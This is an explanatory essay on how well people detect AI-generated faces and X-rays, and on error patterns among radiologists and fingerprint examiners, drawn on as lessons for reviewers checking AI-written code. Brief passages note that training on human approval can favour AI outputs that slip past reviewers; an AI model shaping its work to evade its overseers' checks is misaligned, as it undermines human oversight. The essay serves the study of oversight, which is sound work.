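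That lesson used five images from a single generator, DALL·E 3, while the analysts saw 50 from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly. Kamali and colleagues think the greater variety helped the analysts understand better what generators do badly. This is plausible, since someone who has seen many kinds of failure depends less on any one of them.

But the examples and the test all showed failures of models available in 2024. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn the weaknesses of current generators in half an hour, at least well enough to apply the knowledge immediately. The researchers didn't retest the analysts later, either on the same kind of image or on images from newer models, so the experiment doesn't show how long the knowledge stays useful.

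### Training attention on the whole face

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, asked 45 people to attend to six overall qualities of a face rather than to flaws: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. According to The Martlet, the student newspaper of the University of Victoria in Canada, participants spent about half an hour viewing faces labelled as human or AI and rating each one on all six qualities. Nobody told them how to use the ratings, so they had to discover for themselves that, for example, the more symmetrical faces tended to be artificial.

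Dawel and colleagues then tested the participants on faces they had not seen before. All 45 improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. Average accuracy before training must therefore have been about 50% or lower, which means participants were guessing or, like the ordinary adults in the study by Gray and colleagues, doing worse than guessing. A separate group who took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. A Canadian team then repeated the training online, also with good results.

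The large gain makes sense because people tend to read some of these cues backwards, as Miller and colleagues had found. Participants only had to learn that a familiar cue meant the opposite of what they thought, and labelled examples can teach that quickly.

The experiment doesn't show how much the six qualities contributed, because it had no comparison group that looked at the same labelled faces for half an hour without rating anything. Such a group might have improved nearly as much.

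Participants' confidence also became well calibrated after training. Chen and colleagues saw no such improvement, perhaps because their participants were still right only about 65% of the time. People who feel very sure become well calibrated once they are nearly always right.

### Whether overall impressions last longer than flaws

Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may stay useful for longer than flaws because they reflect biases inherent to generative AI. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a bias might exist because generators exaggerate whatever is most common in their training photographs. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) points out that a software update can fix a malformed ear. Blandness, however, is spread over the whole face. Developers also have little reason to fix it, because customers complain about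 six fingers but rarely about a portrait being too attractive.

Averageness may not remain a useful cue, however. A generator that reproduced the full variety of its training photographs would make distinctive faces as often as they occur in real life. Averageness is therefore a flaw of particular generators, like a malformed ear, and users can partly control it. StyleGAN has a truncation setting that pulls each face towards the average, which reduces both failed images and variety. A deceiver can relax this setting and discard the failed images by hand. With a generator that follows written instructions, the deceiver can ask for a crooked nose and uneven eyes.

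The evidence so far comes from one family of generators. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel calls StyleGAN faces some of the most convincing fakes available, but says her team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI faces. Proportion is one of the six qualities in the training. When the study of hyperrealism appeared in 2023, Dawel gave better proportions as an example of a difference between AI and human faces, and predicted in the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* that the differences would "probably disappear soon".

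Memorability, another of the six, may already suggest AI for some faces and a real person for others. Raters in the study by Miller and colleagues found AI faces less memorable than real ones, but when Sulimani and colleagues gave people a memory test, they recognised the AI faces better. The two results don't strictly conflict, because rating a face as memorable is different from remembering it. Still, someone who learned that forgettable faces are artificial could mistake AI faces that people remember well for real ones. The findings on attractiveness were more consistent, since Sulimani and colleagues also found that people rated AI faces as more attractive.

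An attractive, symmetrical face is evidence of AI only if most real faces in the comparison are less attractive and symmetrical. On a dating site or a company's staff page, where people post flattering and often retouched portraits, judges who relied on these cues would mistake many real faces for AI.

Forgetting is a smaller problem. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024) reports four experiments with 661 people that combined instructions about useful features with practice on examples. Participants did worse than chance on StyleGAN2 faces without the training and better than chance after it. In the two experiments with a retest, they were still above chance 20 days later. But the retest faces came from the same generator, so the result shows only that people remember what they learned.

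### Training on one generation and testing on the next

To find out whether overall impressions remain useful cues for longer than flaws do, researchers would need to train people on one generation of images and test them on a later one. They could randomly assign people to learn about flaws, to rate the six qualities, to look at labelled faces without guidance, or to receive no training. All the faces in the lessons would come from an older generator. The test would mix photographs with new, uncurated faces from that generator and from a recent one of a different type.

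Suppose both kinds of lesson raise d′ by 1 on the older generator. If people who rated the six qualities keep most of that gain on the recent generator and people who studied flaws lose most of theirs, Dawel and colleagues are right. If people who only saw labelled faces do as well as those who rated the qualities, the benefit comes from the examples, not the list of qualities.

A separate group of untrained raters should score all the faces on the six qualities. If their ratings no longer distinguish the recent generator's faces from photographs, the cues are no longer valid, and no lesson based on them could have worked. If the ratings still distinguish the faces but trained people do badly, the lesson is at fault. The ratings might also differ in the opposite direction, for example if the recent generator's faces are more asymmetrical than real ones, in which case trained people would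 do worse than people who had learned nothing.

Researchers could run this experiment now with generators from 2023 and 2026. However, anyone who writes the lesson after seeing the newer faces may favour qualities that happen to have survived, so a stricter version would finalise the lesson before the newer model comes out. It would also need several pairs of generators, because the two generators in a single pair might differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to age, as StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 did.

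## Errors by radiologists and other readers of medical images

Even the longer lessons in these experiments took only about half an hour, whereas radiologists spend years learning to find small abnormalities in images. If expertise stops people from relying on obvious cues, it should do so for radiologists. Researchers have recorded radiologists' mistakes for decades and have recently begun to test radiologists on AI-made scans. Recognising an AI-made scan is an origin judgment, while looking for a tumour is more like a correctness judgment because the reader is searching for a fault.

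### Radiologists and AI-made X-rays

In 2025, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had made half of the images. According to the Radiological Society of North America's statement *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) had noticed that some images were AI-made.

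The 41% figure is the share of radiologists who noticed any synthetic images, but some later accounts get this wrong. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a journal article for doctors about deepfakes, gives it as the share of synthetic images that the radiologists identified. Nobody had yet asked them to classify individual images, so this phase has no hit rate. A radiologist who spotted one synthetic X-ray and missed the other 76 could have been among the seven.

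Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% of the same kind of X-rays correctly. They also judged 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays, and got 70% right. In Hall's *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (2026), Tordjman says that about one in five AI-made X-rays escaped detection. If that holds for the ChatGPT images, the radiologists caught about 80% of them and wrongly flagged about 30% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

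The radiologists' experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and was unrelated to their accuracy. Those who specialised in bones and joints did better than the others, perhaps because the most common cue was in the bones. The radiologists mentioned overly smooth bones in 47% of cases, uniform grain in 35% and unnatural soft tissue in 30%. Tordjman describes the images as "too perfect", with unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. People had described pictures from FLUX.1-dev in much the same way. Hall reports that the researchers think model updates may remove these artifacts.

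*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on images from newer generators. The test mixed 320 real chest X-rays with 1,280 made by OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model, which showed patients with one of four conditions. The radiologists caught only 45% of the AI-made images, but they also flagged only 8% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They could tell the images apart about as well as the radiologists in the earlier study of GPT-4o's images but were much more reluctant to say "AI", so the low detection rate doesn't show that the newer images are far harder to recognise. They flagged 38% of all the images, not knowing that four-fifths were AI-made.

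Sensitivity depended more clearly on how the user made the image. When Wang and colleagues gave the generators only a written description, the radiologists caught 49% of gpt-image-2's X-rays and 64% of Gemini's. When they also supplied a healthy person's real X-ray and asked for the disease to be added, the figures fell to 30% and 38%. Measured against the same real X-rays, d′ fell from 1.4 to 0.9 for gpt-image-2 and from 1.8 to 1.1 for Gemini. A generator that starts from a real X-ray can keep most of that X-ray's anatomy and grain, where many of the old cues were.

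Each radiologist then saw the altered X-rays that he or she had missed, each paired with a real X-ray of the same condition, and had to pick the AI-made one. They were right 82% of the time. One of them had caught only 15 of the 320 X-rays that gpt-image-2 made from real ones, but picked out 61% of the rest in this second test. The missed images therefore contained usable evidence that they were AI-made. Some of the improvement probably came from having a real X-ray for comparison, which a radiologist at work would rarely have.

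### Colonoscopy and MRI

*Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues, 2025) compared an older and a newer technique for generating images. Thirty-two gastroenterologists sorted 24 pictures of polyps into real, synthetic and "augmented", meaning real photographs that someone had flipped, cropped or recoloured. Four of the synthetic pictures came from CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, and four from a newer diffusion model. The doctors identified the CycleGAN pictures as synthetic in all 128 judgments, but the diffusion pictures in only 29 of 128. They called the diffusion pictures real 49 times and augmented 50 times, so they often suspected that something was artificial but attributed it to editing. Senior doctors did no better than residents.

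The doctors tested by Ioanovici and colleagues were right 61% of the time, while guessing among three equally common answers would be right 33% of the time. The paper's conclusion that clinicians detect such images only slightly above chance is therefore too pessimistic.

The contrast between the two techniques may also have exaggerated the difference. Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, warn that blatant fakes can make subtler ones look real by comparison. They used a single diffusion model and showed 53 endoscopists 20 AI-made pictures and 20 real ones. The endoscopists identified 66% of the AI-made pictures and mistook 20% of the real ones for AI-made. This fits the warning, but resolution may also explain it, because these pictures were in high resolution, while Ioanovici and colleagues had shrunk theirs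 to 256 pixels square, which removes fine detail. The endoscopists were less often confident about the AI-made pictures, so at least some of them knew when they were struggling. Several wrote that they had mostly guessed, using reflections and blur.

An older technique can also produce images that experts cannot tell from real ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a model based on CycleGAN to turn one kind of MRI scan into another. Two neuroradiologists with at least ten years of MRI experience judged more than 80% of the synthetic images to be real, and about 82% of the real ones. They agreed closely on which images looked synthetic, so they probably shared a rule unrelated to whether an image was real.

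The table gives d′ and the criterion, c, calculated from the published rates. A positive c means a leaning towards "real".

| Images | AI-made images caught | Real images flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays from GPT-4o (Tordjman) | about 80% | about 30% | about 1.4 | about −0.2 |
| X-rays from newer models (Wang and colleagues) | 45% | 8% | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Polyps, diffusion (Sodmann and colleagues) | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
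| Polyps, diffusion (Ioanovici and colleagues), "synthetic" answers only | 23% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| MRI scans (Wu and colleagues) | 19% | 18% | 0.02 | 0.90 |

In the first three rows, the hit rate varies from 45% to 80% while sensitivity hardly changes. The last two rows are the only ones where readers also had great difficulty telling the images apart. The MRI model worked from real scans, as did the generators behind the most convincing X-rays, and this may matter more than how new the technique is.

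### Looking for one thing and missing another

The ten radiologists who failed to mention AI in the first phase of the X-ray study had been rating quality and making diagnoses. People who concentrate on one task often overlook something unexpected in plain view, an effect known as inattentional blindness. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe demonstrated this effect with 24 experienced radiologists. The radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, which appear as small bright spots. The researchers had inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

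No radiologist has reason to look for a gorilla, so the result may exaggerate how often they miss real diseases they weren't asked about. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn to watch for such incidental findings and may have search routines for them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five radiology papers on the effect, some of which used a clinically relevant object, such as a large breast mass. Similarly, a reviewer checking whether an AI-written program will crash may look directly at a line that sends customer records to the wrong address and not notice the error.

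Finding one abnormality can also make a reader more likely to miss the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, a name that suggests readers are content with the first finding and stop looking. Researchers measure the effect by comparing how often people find a lesion when it is alone and when they have already found another. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* by placing up to two simulated lesions in computer-modelled breasts, so they knew exactly which lesions were present.

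For AI outputs, satisfaction of search would partly offset the loss of obvious cues. A reviewer who found a clumsy bug in an old model's program might overlook a subtle one. If a newer model's program contains only the subtle bug, she should be more likely to find it, provided she searches as carefully as before. But she may search less carefully without the clumsy bug to make her distrust the program.

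### Why readers miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with ordinary people searching computer displays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates in such experiments can reach 40% or more when at most one display in ten contains a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening.

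The usual explanation is a shift in criterion, and it doesn't require any cue to lose validity. Take the reviewer from the worked example before her surface cue failed, when her d′ was 2.24 and she caught 87% of the faults. Now suppose that only 5% of programs are faulty and both of her cues work as well as ever. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the 19-to-1 rule that applied to rare faults earlier puts her criterion at:

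c = ln(19) ÷ d′ = 2.94 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 1.3

She now catches 42% of the faults and flags less than 1% of sound programs. In 1,000 programs, 50 of them faulty, she misses 29 faults instead of the 7 she would have missed at her old threshold, but raises 7 false alarms instead of 125. The change is sensible on these terms, though it halves her catch rate. If missed faults are 19 times as bad as false alarms, she should have kept her old threshold.

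So a falling catch rate is weak evidence that cues have disappeared, since a stricter threshold for flagging could also lower it. False alarms help distinguish the two explanations. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms as well as hits, but in the earlier example the reviewer kept flagging 13% of sound programs after the surface cue stopped working.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Only about 1% of cases in that workload were cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session.

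| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital readings had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The criterion moved as predicted. Sensitivity also seems lower in the hospital, but those figures come from only 100 readings spread over 14 people, so the difference may be due to chance. The two settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers.

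In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found that the proportion of diseased cases made no difference to the area under the ROC curve. This seemed to contradict the effect, but the area covers all thresholds, so a shift in criterion leaves it unchanged. Evans and colleagues explain that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with such a shift. Predicting how many cancers a hospital will miss requires the hit rate at the threshold its radiologists use, which the area doesn't provide.

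A change in threshold may not be the whole explanation. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies in which experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The researchers varied only what they told the radiologists about the number of abnormal images. Those who expected 9 abnormal images spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal X-ray, and those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If a reader stops early or her attention lapses, she may never see the fault, and telling her to flag more doubtful cases won't help her find it.

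The effect also depends on what readers know about how common targets are. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked experts and novices to pick out abnormal white blood cells, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through without telling them. When told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the shift was smaller among experts. Without feedback, both groups changed little or not at all. Lyu and colleagues also describe studies in which people without feedback did the opposite, for example by calling more purple dots "blue" once blue dots became rare.

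A reviewer who gets no feedback and doesn't know how often a model fails might therefore keep her old threshold. But knowing the failure rate is enough to change the threshold, and reviewers can learn from a developer's announcement that a new model makes fewer mistakes. Planting known faults among the real work would make faults seem more common, though in the simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* this increased both hits and false alarms.

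### Following an AI's advice

In all of these reading tasks, the radiologist worked alone. Many radiologists now read scans with an AI system that marks suspicious areas, which gives them a new cue that they may rely on too heavily. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence is called automation bias.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports accuracy by experience. Inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy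 fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers.

These figures compare readers' performance after wrong advice with their performance after right advice, rather than with no advice, so part of each fall may come from missing the help of right advice rather than from being misled. The researchers also made up the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than that of a product hospitals would buy.

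*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first two problems by using a commercial system and having each reader work alone first. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these cases with the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. The researchers told Hall (*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, 2026) that this reflects reduced search effort. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why readers lost nearly half their detections, so they may also have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

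The same readers did not always follow the AI. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The system displayed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the highest score on a healthy woman's mammogram was 35 out of 100, and two of ten readers flagged her with the AI, compared with six without it. Readers may also have been more reluctant to flag anything on the second reading, which would lower both hits and false alarms. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

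Experienced readers may find it easier to reject an AI's false mark than to notice an abnormality it failed to mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI wrongly marked healthy blood vessels in the brain. The share of "unremarkable" ratings for these scans fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but did not change among very experienced readers. An expert can examine the marked spot and reject the mark, but must search the whole image to find an abnormality the AI missed. Relying on the absence of a mark is like treating realistic teeth as proof that a photograph is real, and it fails in the same way if the AI misses the abnormalities that are hardest to see.

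Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a more balanced set of cases. They had radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI advice, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also recalled 53 healthy women for further tests instead of 124. The advice made them better at separating cancer from healthy tissue (d′ rose from 1.33 to 1.75) and more cautious about recalling anyone (c moved from −0.21 to 0.20). The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, and the radiologists moved towards it.

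After seeing the AI's result, readers withdrew suspicions based on subtle signs more readily than those based on clear ones. The first reader withdrew 29% of the suspicions that involved distorted tissue but only 8% of those that involved calcifications. Most of the withdrawals were correct, but they also show that an AI's advice can lead readers to discount subtle signs, which matter most once the obvious ones are gone.

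### What carries over to checking AI work

Tumours have looked much the same for as long as radiologists have studied them, so radiologists' training and textbooks stay valid from year to year. Radiologists still miss cancers that they can find on another day. Rare targets, divided attention and a machine's advice can therefore cause errors even when the cues don't change, and they probably affect reviewers of AI work too. Those reviewers also have the problem that a new model may make different mistakes from the one they learned on.

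Experience helped radiologists resist bad advice but did not help them recognise AI-made images, probably because they had seen thousands of real scans and very few labelled fakes. Experience should help an engineer review AI-written code more than it helped radiologists spot fakes, because reviewing code mainly requires understanding it. It may still mislead her about which mistakes to expect, since most of it comes from reading programs that people wrote.

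Radiologists and code reviewers get little feedback, and they learn about false alarms much sooner than misses. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman for more tests can usually learn the results within weeks, and a reviewer who flags a sound program hears about it from a colleague the same day. Someone who mostly hears about false alarms has good reason to flag less, even if misses do more harm.

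Training on human approval favours programs that get past a reviewer, whereas nothing selects tumours for getting past a radiologist. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of faults than radiologists' miss rates suggest. But a reviewer can easily run a program on as many new inputs as she likes, while a radiologist who wants more evidence has to call the patient back.

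## Errors by fingerprint examiners as databases grow

Unlike radiologists, fingerprint examiners often judge wrong candidates that a computer picked because they resemble the print being identified. Fingerprint databases have also become much larger, which makes the wrong candidates more convincing, so researchers can check whether examiners make more mistakes as a result.

A fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints came from the same finger. Matching a print to the wrong person is a false identification, which is like approving a faulty program that looks correct. Rejecting a true match is like rejecting a sound program.

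### How an examiner compares two prints

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). The examiner first studies the crime-scene print by itself and decides whether it has enough detail to compare. Many crime-scene prints are too small, smudged or distorted. If the print is usable, she puts it beside a print from a known person and looks for corresponding features, mainly points where a ridge ends or splits in two. She can answer that the prints came from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. Professional guidelines require a second examiner to verify identifications but not the other answers.

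No rule sets how many features must match. Thompson points out that examiners take no measurements and that each decides privately how much similarity is enough.

### What a database search selects

If the police already have a suspect, the examiner can compare the suspect's prints directly. Otherwise, the examiner can search a database. Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that the examiner or the software marks where ridges end or split, and the system searches for prints with a similar arrangement. It returns a ranked list, and the examiner usually compares the top 10 to 20 candidates.

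If the police find a suspect through a witness and he didn't leave the print at the scene, his fingerprints would resemble it only by chance. A candidate from a database search always has a fingerprint that resembles the print to some degree, because the system selects candidates by similarity. If the person who left the print isn't in the database, the system still returns the most similar fingerprints it can find.

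An example with invented probabilities shows how much this can matter. Suppose one finger in a billion resembles a particular crime-scene print closely enough to fool an examiner. The chance of at least one look-alike among n fingers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is one in a billion. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) uses the same formula to show how false matches build up over many comparisons. Suppose also that the true source is among the n fingers half the time and always ranks first when present.

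| Fingers compared | Chance of a look-alike | Convincing top candidates who are the true source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one suspect) | 1 in 100 million | almost 100% |
| 10 million | 1% | 99% |
| 580 million | 44% | 69% |
| 1.28 billion | 72% | 58% |

The last two database sizes are those of the FBI's database, which grew from about 58 million people in 2009 to 128 million in 2021, according to *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, a set of draft instructions for a test of examiners. The chance of a look-alike would vary widely between prints and be highest for small, smudged ones with few features.

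The illustration leaves out that a larger database is more likely to contain the true source. *The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* (2014) simulated both this advantage and the increase in close look-alikes. As the database grew, the chance of finding the true source levelled off while the number of close look-alikes kept rising, so the ability to tell true matches from look-alikes first improved and then got worse.

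Forensic scientists call a very similar print from a different person a close non-match. The best-known case is Brandon Mayfield's, whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombing through a fingerprint. Vanderplas and colleagues cite an official review that listed the size of the database as one root cause of the error. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) adds that the print had a small, ambiguous feature near the bottom. An examiner could read it as a ridge that splits and rejoins or as a dot, and could easily give it too much weight because it stood out.

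A fingerprint database search is similar to curation of AI outputs, since the judge sees the items from a fixed pool that look most right. Training a model on human approval goes further because it changes the pool. When an examiner rejects one candidate from a database, the next one doesn't become more convincing. The search also selects only for the features it encodes, so a wrong candidate's other details, such as the exact shape of a ridge's edge, should agree with the crime-scene print no more often than a random person's would. If the print is clear enough to show these details, they give the examiner a fairly independent check. A reviewer of a model trained on approval has no such check, because any feature that affects her ratings can also affect the training.

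### Errors on a broad range of difficult pairs

Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. The non-matching pairs came from difficult searches of the FBI's database. In 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, the examiners made six false identifications, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of the examiners made this mistake at least once.

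Close look-alikes don't seem to have caused most of the false identifications. No two examiners made the same error, and a large majority of examiners correctly excluded five of the six pairs. The six errors involved five crime-scene prints, four of which came from galvanized metal. Processing often made the ridges of prints on this metal look light instead of dark, against a complicated background. A second examiner working independently would probably have caught all six errors.

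The missed matches look more like the result of a misleading surface cue. Distortion made the ridges seem to flow in a different pattern in most of the pairs that examiners missed most often. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one such pair, and none identified it. A second opinion helps less when the same pairs mislead many people. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent.

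During the test, 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded a match, but 65% said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training. More experienced examiners were not more accurate, perhaps because casework provides so little feedback. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes people whom examiners had identified as the source of a print and whose convictions were later overturned. In some of these cases, no later report withdrew the identification. Some of the identifications may have been correct, since an innocent person can touch an object at a crime scene, but an examiner who was wrong would not have found out.

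### Errors on two close non-matches

*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reports a combined false identification rate of 22% on two close non-matches, more than 100 times the rate that Ulery and colleagues found. Senior examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies judged the two pairs as part of a mandatory online test. In each pair, they saw eight features that agreed, followed by one that did not. Seventeen of 107 examiners (15.9%) wrongly identified one pair as a match, and 27 of 96 (28.1%) wrongly identified the other.

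Written comments suggest that the examiners who made these errors often noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller number noticed a difference but dismissed it as an artifact. Skin stretches and surfaces vary, so examiners expect some differences even between two prints of the same finger. After finding eight points of agreement, they can easily explain a difference away.

The instructions may have raised the error rate by discouraging "inconclusive" answers, in keeping with Chinese practice, so some examiners who were unsure may have chosen "identification" instead. However, Eldridge and colleagues report that two earlier studies had used the first pair, and that 11 of 124 examiners (9%) in one and 3 of 29 (10%) in the other made false identifications. The pair therefore explains most of the gap between these results and the 0.1%.

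Close non-matches also differ widely from one another. Eldridge and colleagues cite another test, with 158 experts and five close non-matches, in which the rate was only 2.2%. Two pairs are too few to show what usually happens with close non-matches, let alone with database searches in general.

Errors like these are harder for a second examiner to catch. If 28% of examiners falsely match a pair of prints, two examiners working independently will both make that error about 8% of the time.

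### Errors after the database doubled in size

The FBI's newer system, Next Generation Identification, searches a larger database with better software. According to the instructions for the 2022 test, the researchers therefore expected its wrong candidates to be much more similar to the crime-scene prints. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this led to more errors. They assigned 156 US examiners 100 pairs each, 80 of them non-matching, and collected 14,224 responses. The examiners didn't know what proportion of the pairs were non-matching (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

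| Answer | Matching pairs (2,830 responses) | Non-matching pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false identifications, and no two participants made the same one. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the false identification rate had risen since the earlier study, although the database had more than doubled. This is good evidence against a general collapse in accuracy.

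The low average in this study is unlikely to conceal a few very misleading pairs. The average would also be 0.2% if one wrong candidate in 100 fooled 22% of examiners and the rest fooled nobody. But about 75 examiners responded to each non-matching pair, so a pair as misleading as those in the Chinese test would have produced about 16 false identifications, and no pair in this study produced more than one.

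But the study had only 151 non-matching pairs, so such cases could make up as much as 2% of the wrong candidates without appearing in it. According to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* (June 2026), the FBI's system handles about 24,800 crime-scene print searches a month. If one search in 1,000 turned up a very misleading look-alike, examiners would face about 25 a month.

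The 0.1% from the earlier study is the share of non-matching comparisons that ended in a false identification. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes it as one wrong identification in every 1,000, but the share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many non-matching candidates examiners compare.

For example, suppose examiners run 1,000 searches and compare the top ten candidates each time, and the true source is on the list in 300 of them. At the rates in the 2022 test, they would make about 188 correct identifications and 19 false ones, so 9% of their identifications would be wrong. The real share is probably much lower, because candidates further down the list are easier to exclude and a second examiner would catch many of the errors.

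### Inconclusive answers and awareness of the test

An examiner can avoid errors by declining to reach a conclusion. One examiner in the study by Ulery and colleagues never wrongly excluded a match, but correctly identified only 16% of the matching pairs and excluded only 5% of the non-matching ones. Researchers can't easily mark an "inconclusive" answer as right or wrong, because examiners have no agreed standard for how much detail a conclusion requires. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often examiners reached a conclusion.

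Examiners can still express doubt by answering "inconclusive". In a follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), 72 examiners judged some of the same pairs again after about seven months. They repeated 89% of their identifications, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive. A code reviewer who must approve or reject a program has no such option, so her doubtful cases are more likely to end in errors.

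The examiners in all these studies knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful. A laboratory in Houston avoided this problem by mixing test cases into ordinary casework. Gardner and Neuman (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, report that the laboratory's examiners made no false identifications, though they made other kinds of error. The tests covered 376 prints over two and a half years, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. The result is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out a false identification rate several times higher than 0.1%, and the prints may have included few close non-matches.

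In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) object that the published accuracy figures come from only a few studies and don't measure the accuracy of any particular method. Examiners follow no standard procedure, so the figures average the results of people working in different ways. Examiners at another laboratory could do considerably better or worse.

### How a small shift in threshold changes an identification's worth

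Examiners keep false identifications rare partly by demanding a lot of evidence, so they also miss some true matches. Ulery and colleagues note that the profession regards a false identification as the more serious error. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes the same preference in a study of palm prints, where examiners made false identifications on 0.7% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 9.5% of the matching ones.

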